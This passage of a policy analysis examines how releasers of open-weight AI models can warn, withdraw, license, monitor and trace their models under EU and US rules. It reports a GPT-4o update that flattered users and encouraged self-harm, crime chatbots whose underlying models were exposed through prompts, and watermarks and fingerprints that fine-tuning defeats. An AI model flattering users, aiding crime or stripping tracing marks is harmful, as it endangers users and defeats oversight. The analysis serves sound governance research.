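A steward can do nearly all of this without knowing its users. The arrangement works partly because the Act also places duties on manufacturers that build open-source components into their products. From December 2027, they must take care when choosing components and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer. Because manufacturers know what they have installed, they can match an advisory to a product more easily than the steward can.

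The Act covers cybersecurity, so it would do little about the chest-pain fault. It is also doubtful whether a file of weights counts as software by itself, and a company that releases models as part of its business may be closer to a manufacturer than to a steward. But lawmakers could divide the work in the same way for models. The releaser would publish an advisory and tell an authority, and the start-up would have to know which model it had built on and check for warnings. Colorado's clause required developers to tell an authority but not to publish an advisory, so a deployer unknown to the developer might never have received the warning.

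### Withdrawals, recalls and fixes

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks become unacceptable. For AI systems, the AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure aimed at stopping further supply, and recall as one aimed at getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A releaser can take a model down from its own page but can't disable copies that have already been downloaded. Because the definition depends on the measure's aim, a public request to delete every copy might technically count as a recall, even if nobody acted on it.

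Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and ChatGPT's users didn't have to read a warning or install anything. Casper and colleagues don't suggest that gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August, had a similar fault, but OpenAI couldn't have reversed that release if it had.

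A closed developer can withdraw a model even when it doesn't know who its users are. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It restored the models after the department lifted the restrictions. A developer that releases a model's weights could warn every deployer if it had a complete list of them, but it still couldn't stop any of them from using the model.

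Corrected versions of open-weight models have a similar problem. As Tse and colleagues point out, the host of a closed model can apply a fix for everyone, but an open-weight update works only if downstream developers adopt it. In the triage case, the hobbyist would have to repeat the medical fine-tuning on the corrected model. Then someone would have to compress the result, the inference provider would have to offer it, and the start-up would have to retest its assistant. Any of them might reasonably refuse, since the new version could be worse at something they depend on.

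A smaller fix might spread further. The releaser could suggest that the start-up instruct its assistant to treat chest pain as urgent in every language. This would be less reliable than retraining, but the start-up could do it the same day without waiting for the hobbyist.

### What stopping further distribution still achieves

Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain usable. The benefit depends on whom the releaser wants to stop. People who would have chosen the model unaware of the fault will mostly choose another. gpt-oss-120b is reportedly downloaded over 3 million times a month. At that rate, even a short delay in withdrawing a faulty model could matter, although many of those downloads are automated.

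The automated downloads give the releaser a crude way to warn deployers it has never heard of. If a company's server fetches the weights from the releaser's page each time it starts, removing the files will cause an error that someone will have to investigate. Removal could also shut down a medical service without notice, so the releaser should announce the date beforehand. Removing the files would have no effect in the triage case, because the inference provider's copy came from another page.

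Determined attackers are much harder to stop. They can keep their copy or get one from somebody else, and a permissive licence lets others keep sharing the model. Tse and colleagues therefore say that if a released model later proves too dangerous, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host other people's copies. Withdrawal also works better in the first days after release, before others have copied the model widely and built on it.

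A releaser withdrawing a model could remove only the weights and leave the page up with an explanation. Deleting the whole page would also remove the model card and any warning on it, and would break the links from derivatives that name the model as their parent. For the chest-pain fault, even removing the weights may go too far, because the model might still be good at translation or writing code. A prominent warning with a corrected version would protect new users without taking the model away from everyone else.

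### The House "kill switch" bill

In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require some AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

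The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January.

A company that only publishes weights would almost certainly fall outside the bill. To be covered, a company has to meet all of these conditions:

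- It operates the AI system, or a larger system that includes it.
- It offers the technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting affiliates' revenue.

A free download fails the revenue condition and probably the one before it. Courts usually interpret catch-all phrases like "similar mechanism" in light of the examples that precede them, and in both examples here the company keeps running the model, though someone could argue that a download also qualifies.

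The computing behind the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Some large open-weight models may not reach that figure. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $80 million.

The bill could still apply to open-weight models through the companies that host them. An inference provider runs the model and sells access through an interface, so the department could order a provider that met the cost and revenue thresholds to stop serving it. That would cut off the start-up in the triage case, unless the start-up ran the model on its own server.

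The bill is less clear about a company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. The company would have to be able to "shut down such technology". It can comply if this means its own service, but if it means every copy, a covered company could not legally publish a covered model's weights. The first interpretation fits better with the bill's other requirements, which concern accounts, user access and computing power. But the department would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies make model weights available, so it could change how the bill treats open releases.

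Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises kill-switch proposals for leaving it unclear what the switch would turn off. Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have mainly closed models in mind. In an August interview published by his office (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

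The bill also handles warnings differently from Colorado. After an emergency order, a company would have to notify each operator or user "to the extent practicable". A company with no list of them would still have to do what was practical to reach them. For a releaser under a similar rule, that could mean a public advisory, a notice on the model page and messages to the inference providers it could identify. The releaser could do this without knowing the clinic's name, and a regulator could check whether it had.

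## Licence terms and acceptable use policies

A developer that can't stop a deployer after publishing a model's weights can still prohibit certain uses in the terms it attaches to them. The EU's Code of Practice suggests changing a model's licence as one way to restrict it, and some developers present such terms to officials as a safeguard. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could make AI systems less fair in areas such as health care, Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024).

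Whether a list of forbidden uses obliges a deployer the releaser has never met depends on the list's legal form.

### What makes a term binding

A copyright licence permits something that copyright law would otherwise forbid, such as copying or adapting a work. The owner can attach conditions, and someone who breaks one loses the permission and infringes the copyright. The owner doesn't need to know who that person is, because copyright holds against everyone. An American appeals court used this reasoning for an open-source software licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. But it applies only if copyright protects what is being licensed.

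A contract can cover material that isn't protected by copyright, but it binds only the people who agree to it. In the United States, clicking "I accept" before a download is usually enough to show agreement. A link to the terms that visitors could easily miss often isn't, because courts require reasonable notice.

An acceptable use policy on its own is only a statement of what the releaser wants. It gains legal force when a licence or contract incorporates it.

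Suppose the releaser in the triage case forbids medical advice, as one licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion does, and makes visitors accept this before they download the model. The hobbyist accepts, so publishing a medical version arguably breaks a contract. The hobbyist's page doesn't mention the terms, so the person who gets the model there and compresses it never agrees to them, and neither does the inference provider. If copyright protects the weights, both still need permission to copy them, and the releaser could sue. Otherwise, the releaser has a claim against the hobbyist but probably nobody else.

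The releaser can't enforce its terms against the clinic under either theory, because the clinic never accepted them and doesn't copy the weights, which stay on the inference provider's computers. A releaser could bind the clinic only through a chain of contracts in which each party imposes the terms on the next. Some licences require this, but if one party leaves the terms out, the parties after it aren't bound.

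### The terms of some major releases

Chae and colleagues compared the use restrictions of several model families. The table adds the rules on passing terms along, and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

| Model | Forbidden uses | What a redistributor must pass on | Response to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Illegal, harmful and deceptive uses; failing to tell end users about known dangers | The licence; derivatives' names must begin with "Llama" | Meta can terminate the licence |
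| Gemma (2024 terms) | Illegal, harmful and deceptive uses; sexually explicit content | The agreement, with its use restrictions written into any further agreement | Google can restrict use |
| DeepSeek (own licence) | Illegal, harmful and deceptive uses; military use; some automated decisions | The licence, with its use restrictions written into any further agreement | DeepSeek can restrict use |
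| Qwen (Apache 2.0) | None in the licence; a separate policy bans harmful and some high-risk uses | The Apache licence, but not the policy | Warnings or removal, under the policy |
| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | None in the licence; a short policy asks users to obey the law | The Apache licence | None in the licence |

Llama's acceptable use policy bans hiding known dangers. This passes a duty of disclosure to the start-up, which is best placed to carry it out because it can reach the clinic and the releaser can't. The policy also bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, but it is unclear whether that covers a triage assistant whose suggestions a nurse checks.

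Google and DeepSeek reserve the right to restrict use of their models, but they have no technical means of doing so on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek has moved away from its own licence, releasing R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025. Its distilled models are built on other companies' smaller models and carry both the MIT licence and the original model's terms.

The lack of restrictions attracts some deployers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that gpt-oss suits the US government because officials can run it on classified networks without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. OpenAI did attach a short usage policy, but it hardly weakens this argument.

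Restrictive terms are in the minority. Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0, while 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. The researchers left out Qwen's policy because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would have raised the share with a policy to about 40%.

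In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on the site, of which only about 650,000 had any licence. They report that 12.1% of models had behavioural-use licences, which forbid named uses, and 61.5% had open-source ones. These figures must be shares of the licensed models. The wording of behavioural-use licences has started to converge. McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that assembles such licences from standard clauses, and developers used it to generate 308 licences in fourteen months. This demand shows that many developers want to restrict how others use their work, but it does not show whether users comply.

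### A permissive licence with a separate use policy

Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website. The licence grants everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to reproduce, modify and distribute the work. Its conditions for redistribution include providing a copy of the licence and keeping attribution notices, but not avoiding high-risk uses. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly prohibit use restrictions but leaves no room for them, so the licence often overrides an added policy.

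Alibaba could argue that the policy is a separate contract. It would have to show that the deployer agreed to the policy, or at least had fair notice of it, which is difficult when the model's page doesn't mention it. If the releaser in the triage case had also failed to mention its policy, the start-up could have read every document supplied with the model and reasonably concluded that medical use was allowed.

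The policy makes more sense for people who use Qwen through Alibaba's own service, where the company can impose sanctions such as warning account holders and removing content.

A releaser that combines the two documents might defend the policy as guidance. That is coherent, but the releaser can't then cite the policy as a binding restriction when a regulator asks how the releaser limits misuse. OpenAI's combination causes less trouble because deployers already have to obey the law.

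### Whether courts would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, doubt that American courts would enforce most AI terms of use. They argue first that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI for an image to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison applies to training too. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

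The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Their distinction is reasonable, but there is no settled precedent on weights.

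A developer could look for copyright elsewhere in the release:

- It probably owns the software that runs the model, but users can switch to other software.
- It might claim the training data as a creative compilation, but automated filters do most of the selecting, and other people own most of the contents.
- It could argue that the model has memorised text the developer owns. That would support the authors who are suing AI companies for storing their books in models.

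*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* takes a more confident view of the law. It treats models as software components and notes that courts have enforced open-source conditions as copyright conditions. But those decisions concerned code that people wrote, so they don't settle whether anyone owns the weights. The answer may also differ by country. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, but the EU has a separate database right that the United States lacks.

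Without copyright, a releaser has to rely on contract. Henderson and Lemley's second premise is that a contract binds only its parties. This is the strongest part of their argument because it doesn't depend on a new court ruling. People regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and anyone who downloads those copies has not agreed to the original terms. The releaser could sue the person who changed or removed the licence, but that person may be a hobbyist with little money, and the copies would remain in use.

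Even a clear agreement might fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how broadly the rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit applied preemption more broadly in 2022, when it rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, against Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against X Corp., the owner of the social network X, in a dispute over the copying of public posts, reasoning that the company was using its terms to build a private copyright system.

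These rulings put some terms at greater risk than others. A ban on training a competing model resembles a copyright because it controls copying and adaptation. A ban on impersonating real people protects someone's privacy or reputation, so a court could more easily treat it as different from a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley accept that narrow responsible-use terms might survive, especially against someone who actually agreed to them and in courts that follow *ProCD*.

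Their remaining premise is that remedies are weak. If the triage assistant gives dangerous advice, the patient is harmed, but the releaser may lose nothing that a court can measure in money. A court order could stop the start-up but wouldn't affect other copies. Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't exceed their authorised access to a computer merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose, and a person who has downloaded the weights already has access to the whole model.

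A releaser has a plausible claim against a company that accepted specific terms and then clearly broke them. The releaser would have to win an untested argument about copyright before it could enforce those terms against a deployer further down the chain.

### Enforcement so far

By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion models contained terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people used the models to make such images.

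Meta came closest to enforcing its rights in an open model. In March 2023 it sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

In January 2024, OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI cited its usage policies, which had given the developer notice of what to expect. Enforcing them was easier than enforcing the licence of an open-weight model, because OpenAI controlled the developer's account and could act without proving a breach in court.

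Public authorities can pursue misuse without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images without consent. The case relied on California's unfair competition law, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a developer's terms.

Cost only partly explains why developers have held back from enforcing their terms, since some are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that they also fear setting a bad precedent. Many trained their models on material collected from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so they benefit if courts refuse to enforce such terms and would make unsympathetic plaintiffs.

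### How often restrictions survive downstream

A licence restriction can influence only people who know about it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether licences carry over from popular models to public applications whose code loads them. They compared the licences on 362,424 links between models and applications and counted 128,568 (35.5%) as violations of the model's licence. In most of these cases, a model with a machine-learning licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, was used in an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application that kept a licence of that kind.

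*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences remained in place in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive licence.

The 35.5% violation rate is a share of all links, including those from permissively licensed models, which had few obligations to lose. It is therefore compatible with almost no restrictions surviving. If 36 out of 100 links started from a restricted model and all 36 lost the restriction, the violation rate would be only 36%.

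The 0.4% and 4.2% survival rates come from different samples, so the increase doesn't show that developers became more careful. The later figure, 4.2%, covers only chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a recognised licence. About 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the rest could not appear in a chain. A model also appears in a separate chain for each of its datasets, which gives extra weight to models that list many.

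Neither figure measures proven breaches. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and a programmer can publish that code under the MIT licence without claiming that the model is MIT-licensed too. In their earlier study, Jewitt and colleagues counted this as a violation because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they applied two compatibility tables designed mainly for ordinary software, the violation rate fell to 3.2% with one and 1.1% with the other. They think those tables miss AI-specific terms, which is fair, but the gap shows how much the 35.5% figure depends on one reading of the licences.

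Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge in their later study that the labels may also be wrong, because uploaders to Hugging Face choose their own. The labels also don't show how anyone uses a model. Developers can leave a ban on surveillance out of an application's licence without ever spying on anyone, or keep the ban and ignore it.

The code-writing model StarCoder has a machine-learning licence. *Don't Trust the Label* found 321 applications in the chains it studied that used StarCoder and had a known licence, and 314 of them (98%) had dropped the machine-learning category. Suppose a programmer builds a coding assistant on StarCoder and publishes it under the MIT licence, and a company then adopts the assistant. If the software fetches the weights from StarCoder's own page, someone at the company may still come across the terms there. If it uses a copy stored elsewhere, the company sees only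 a licence that allows any use, and could break StarCoder's terms without knowing they exist.

Licence restrictions also disappear when developers adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. These changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive licences or to copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Many of the parent models in the other 85% already had permissive licences, so an unchanged licence doesn't always mean that restrictions survived.

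The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness probably explains some of the change too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that people drop even undemanding terms. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of permissively labelled models, and when a model did include complete notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Developers gain little by deleting a copyright notice, so many may just pay little attention to licences.

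### What terms can do without a lawsuit

In response to doubts about enforcement, Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can set shared expectations even where legal action is impractical. Hosting platforms can cite a breach when they remove a model, and other users can report obvious violations. Chae and colleagues also recommend requiring people to acknowledge the terms before downloading a model, which would help with both notice and assent.

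Licence terms probably have the most effect on established companies. An inference provider with lawyers, investors and large customers has reasons to avoid an obvious breach even if it might win in court. Someone making sexual images anonymously has little reason to comply. A licence may therefore discourage careless or risky use by identifiable businesses while doing little about deliberate abuse. The licence audits can't test this, because they don't compare how people behave with and without restrictions.

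Use restrictions also have drawbacks. Henderson and Lemley warn that broad terms can deter honest research and give a few companies control over what people may do with AI. They think blanket bans on medical diagnosis could harm society if they became widespread. In the triage case, such a ban might discourage a careful hospital while an anonymous developer ignored it. The releaser would also know too little about the deployers to judge reliably which medical uses were safe.

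Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute can bind a start-up even if it has not seen the releaser's licence.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, combines the two approaches. Covered providers must mark AI-generated content with hidden information about its origin, and must require licensees by contract to keep this function working. If a provider knows that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the Act itself imposes the licensee's duty to stop, it may matter less whether copyright protects the weights.

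A developer that releases open weights can't revoke the licence of someone whose breach it hasn't discovered. A duty to revoke would also be hard to comply with if the developer had granted an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0. Someone who got the model from a hobbyist's page may not be a licensee.

### A licence tailored to open weights

Chae and colleagues have drafted a revised version of Apache 2.0 for open-weight models. It replaces the language of source code with terms such as "Model", "Derivative Models" and "Output". It also attaches Meta's Llama 4 policy as an exhibit and makes compliance with it a condition of use. The releaser can end the licence of anyone who commits a material breach, and that person must then stop using and distributing the model. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence.

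Qwen's terms would no longer conflict if the licence included the use policy and stated that the policy overrides the broad grant of rights. A start-up that read the licence would then know which uses the releaser had forbidden.

The draft also requires anyone who publishes a model built from the original, or trained on its outputs, to begin the new model's name with the original's. In the triage case, this could help the start-up identify the chat model behind the compressed medical version and look for warnings about it. The rule would be awkward to apply to a model built from several others, since each one's licence could require its name to come first.

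The draft doesn't solve the problem of enforcing terms against people who haven't agreed to them, such as someone who receives a copy without the licence. It grants permission under the releaser's "intellectual property or other rights", which covers more than copyright but can't create a right the law doesn't recognise. The draft also allows termination when a user is "found" to be in material breach, without specifying who makes that finding.

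One clause appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts people who receive the model inside a finished product from "this Section", presumably so that they don't have to follow the naming rule. But that section also grants the rights to use the model, so read literally, the clause would leave those people without permission to use it.

Adopting the licence would also mean that the model no longer counts as open source, because the Open Source Initiative doesn't accept licences that restrict fields of use. Its releaser might then lose the EU's exemption from some documentation duties. Businesses already understand Apache 2.0, but many would have to ask a lawyer about the new version. Modifiers who drop Llama's terms today would have little more reason to keep the new ones.

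## Monitoring misuse and reporting incidents

A developer can act on a breach of its licence, or on a fault or crime involving its model, only after learning of it. EU law therefore requires developers of the most capable models to keep gathering information after release and to report serious incidents.

Developers can learn about use directly, by reading what people type and how the model answers, or indirectly, from complaints, news stories, malware and modified versions on public sites. Only the direct method requires observing deployers, which a releaser can't do for any copy on someone else's computer. In the triage case, the releaser can't read what patients type at the clinic, but a nurse who notices bad advice could still report it.

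### The eleven methods in Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice covers post-market monitoring, which means gathering information on a model's use and effects after the model becomes available. Signatories do this to find out whether its systemic risks might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the risk report they gave the AI Office. They have to take into account the European Commission's list of eleven example methods, but they don't have to use all of them.

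| Method | Way of learning | Available for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from end users | Traces | Yes, if users know whose model it is |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Traces | Yes |
| Incident reporting forms | Traces | Yes |
| Bug bounties (payments for finding faults) | Traces | Yes |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Traces | Yes |
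| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Traces | Yes |
| Searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Traces | Yes |
| Supporting outside research | Traces | Yes |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Watching | Only on the releaser's own service |
| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions | Traces | Partly |
| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | Watching | Not relevant |

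A releaser can still use the first eight methods, and public weights make community evaluation and outside research easier. Collecting information about breaches works only if the releaser has restricted use and somebody notices and reports a breach. The last method concerns the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Developers of closed models often hide this reasoning from users, and the Commission gives hidden reasoning as an example for models whose weights are not public. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

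Many developers that release model weights also run a chatbot or sell access to their models. If a signatory provides an AI system that uses its own model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model in that system. The signatory can learn from the logs what kinds of misuse people attempt, and some of the same attempts probably occur on private copies. But the logs are a poor guide to how often private copies are misused, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs.

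Measure 3.5 also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Evaluators should be able to test the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one never trained to refuse. Publishing the weights gives them the most capable version. A developer that keeps an unrestricted version for its own tests may have to let evaluators use it under controlled conditions. The developer also can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

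### Whether traces serve the purpose

Measure 3.5 is meant to reassess the model's risk, so a releaser doesn't need to identify everyone who misuses it. A few well-documented cases could be enough to show that the model helps with a kind of attack its developer had thought it couldn't help with.

Traces of misuse are much less useful for estimating how common it is. A releaser that finds forty reports of fraud involving its model can't tell whether fraud is rare or a large part of the model's use unless it knows how many people use the model, and download counts don't measure that. This matters more for scams, where the total damage depends on how many there are, than for the gravest harms, where one credible case might change the assessment.

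Traces of misuse are also more useful the earlier they appear. Attacks on computers leave malicious code and damaged systems that defenders can study, sometimes early enough to prevent further attacks. But someone who uses a private copy of a model to plan a biological attack may leave no public sign until people fall ill, so searching forums after release can't replace worst-case testing for that risk before release.

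Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring after release partly to guide the development of later systems. A developer that finds criminals using its model can't withdraw their copies, but it can change what it filters from the next model's training data or decide not to publish that model's weights.

### How misuse has come to light

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. One of their sources is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed. The charity's analysts examined what offenders posted on a dark-web forum.

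Casper and colleagues also cite work by Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, on language models adapted for crime. In 2025 Simonovich described two chatbots that sellers advertised on a hacking forum under the name WormGPT. Simonovich used prompts to extract details of the underlying models. One chatbot used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used xAI's Grok, apparently through xAI's own interface. xAI could therefore look for the account behind the second chatbot and close it, but Mistral had no such way to cut off a copy of Mixtral running elsewhere.

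In both cases, outsiders found the evidence by looking where offenders gathered, which is one of the methods in Measure 3.5. A releaser could have done the same without access to any deployer's system. But these offenders had to be visible to somebody because they were sharing or selling something. The cases don't show how much unadvertised misuse happens on private machines.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and ancestry tests

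Three kinds of technique can help a developer find out whether a model it released produced a suspicious text or powers a suspicious chatbot.

A watermark marks the text a model produces. Language models write one token at a time, usually choosing among several plausible ones. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 should fall in the favoured half. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million such texts. But in 20 tokens, a count of 14 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the test is much less reliable for a one-line answer.

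A closed developer can add this kind of watermark on its own servers. Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses the software, so an open-weight developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

A developer can fingerprint a model, so that it can be identified later, by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question or by adding a faint statistical pattern to its weights. The developer can ask the question through a chat window, but needs the weights file to check for the pattern. In the triage case, the developer could ask the start-up's assistant the secret question if the assistant were open to the public.

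An ancestry test checks whether two models' weights are more alike than chance would explain, so it doesn't need a planted mark. Training usually starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have largely unrelated weights, but a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. The tool modelDNA uses this principle, and other researchers have reconstructed model family trees from weights alone.

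Some of these techniques withstand changes to a model better than others. According to Casper and colleagues, a 2025 evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues found that current text watermarks can become undetectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning and compression. The model in the triage case has undergone both, although nobody was trying to hide anything. Some fingerprints are considerably more robust, but Casper and colleagues know of none that reliably withstands a determined effort to remove it. Researchers also lack a standard test for how well marks hold up after several modifications in a row. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still judged watermarks and fingerprints harder to maintain in open weights than on a closed service, but they think marks make anonymous misuse more difficult and help investigators afterwards.

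Existing ancestry tests don't work well on models that combine several parents or for detecting copied answers. A method that Kuditipudi and colleagues introduced in 2025 may help detect copied answers because it doesn't require access to the weights.

Searching a whole platform is also difficult. Comparing two models takes little computation, but a releaser looking for descendants of its model on Hugging Face would have to check about 3 million models, and new ones arrive every day. If the test gave a false match once in 10,000 comparisons, the search would produce about 300 false matches. The releaser would need other evidence before accusing anyone of misusing its model.

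Few developers seem to use these techniques. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and for several image and video generators associated with deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned methods for tracing a model. The researchers caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

### Why tracing a model doesn't identify its deployer

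Everyone who downloads a model normally gets the same file, with the same fingerprint. If the releaser found that fingerprint in the start-up's assistant, it would know that the assistant descends from its model, but not who built the assistant, who runs it or which clinic bought it. It might learn some of this from the assistant's website, if there is one. If the releaser found only a watermarked text on a forum, it would know which model family produced the text but nothing about the person who requested it. A closed developer with the same text could search its logs for the account that requested it.

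A releaser could instead put a different mark in each copy and record who received it. That would require gated downloads, and in the triage case the record would still identify only the hobbyist. If someone re-uploaded the file without permission, the record would be even less useful, because thousands of people might then have the same marked copy.

Tracing is still useful when somebody already has evidence of harm. If a patient's family or a journalist brings the releaser a transcript from the assistant, the releaser can check whether its model was involved, which can determine whether it has to report an incident.

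### What experts and releasers say about monitoring

The standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 publications. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring. One participant said such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The reviewed publications cite the lack of a central body that sees how people use an open model, and the continuing cost of reviewing that use.

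Several of the report's other findings concern the methods still available to releasers. Participants said that many organisations don't monitor breaches of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child abuse material. They were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also thought that incident monitoring depends too heavily on what journalists happen to cover. According to research in the review, each incident database uses its own criteria, and people may not report a problem if reporting takes effort or they don't know they can.

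Rao and colleagues collected opinions and arguments, so their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how much misuse goes undetected. It focuses on monitoring individual AI systems and excludes the spread of models through the wider ecosystem, which may be why it discusses open weights only briefly.

In their own documents, releasers make only modest claims about what they can monitor. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, commits the company to watching for malicious cyber use "across our products", which covers services Meta runs, such as its chatbot. For external incidents, the framework describes a programme that identifies them from sources inside and outside the company. Meta also promises to update its published risk report promptly if a model is involved in a major incident. The framework doesn't describe a way to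 observe downloaded weights, and it lists better monitoring after deployment as a subject for future research.

The gap has practical consequences for Meta, which said when it announced the framework that the same standards apply to open, controlled and closed releases. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the company returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Meta can monitor abuse and log use only on its own services, so meeting the same monitoring standard for open releases requires different methods.

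OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that it can't add safeguards or revoke access once attackers have the weights. Tse and colleagues go further in the framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, writing that developers of open weights can't monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Z.AI publishes the GLM models, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

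### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code sets out how signatories find, document and report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. They have to consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 and review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must tell modifiers, system builders, users and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the authorities. A releaser can do all of this with a public reporting form, a link to it in the model card, and staff who read the news.

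The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
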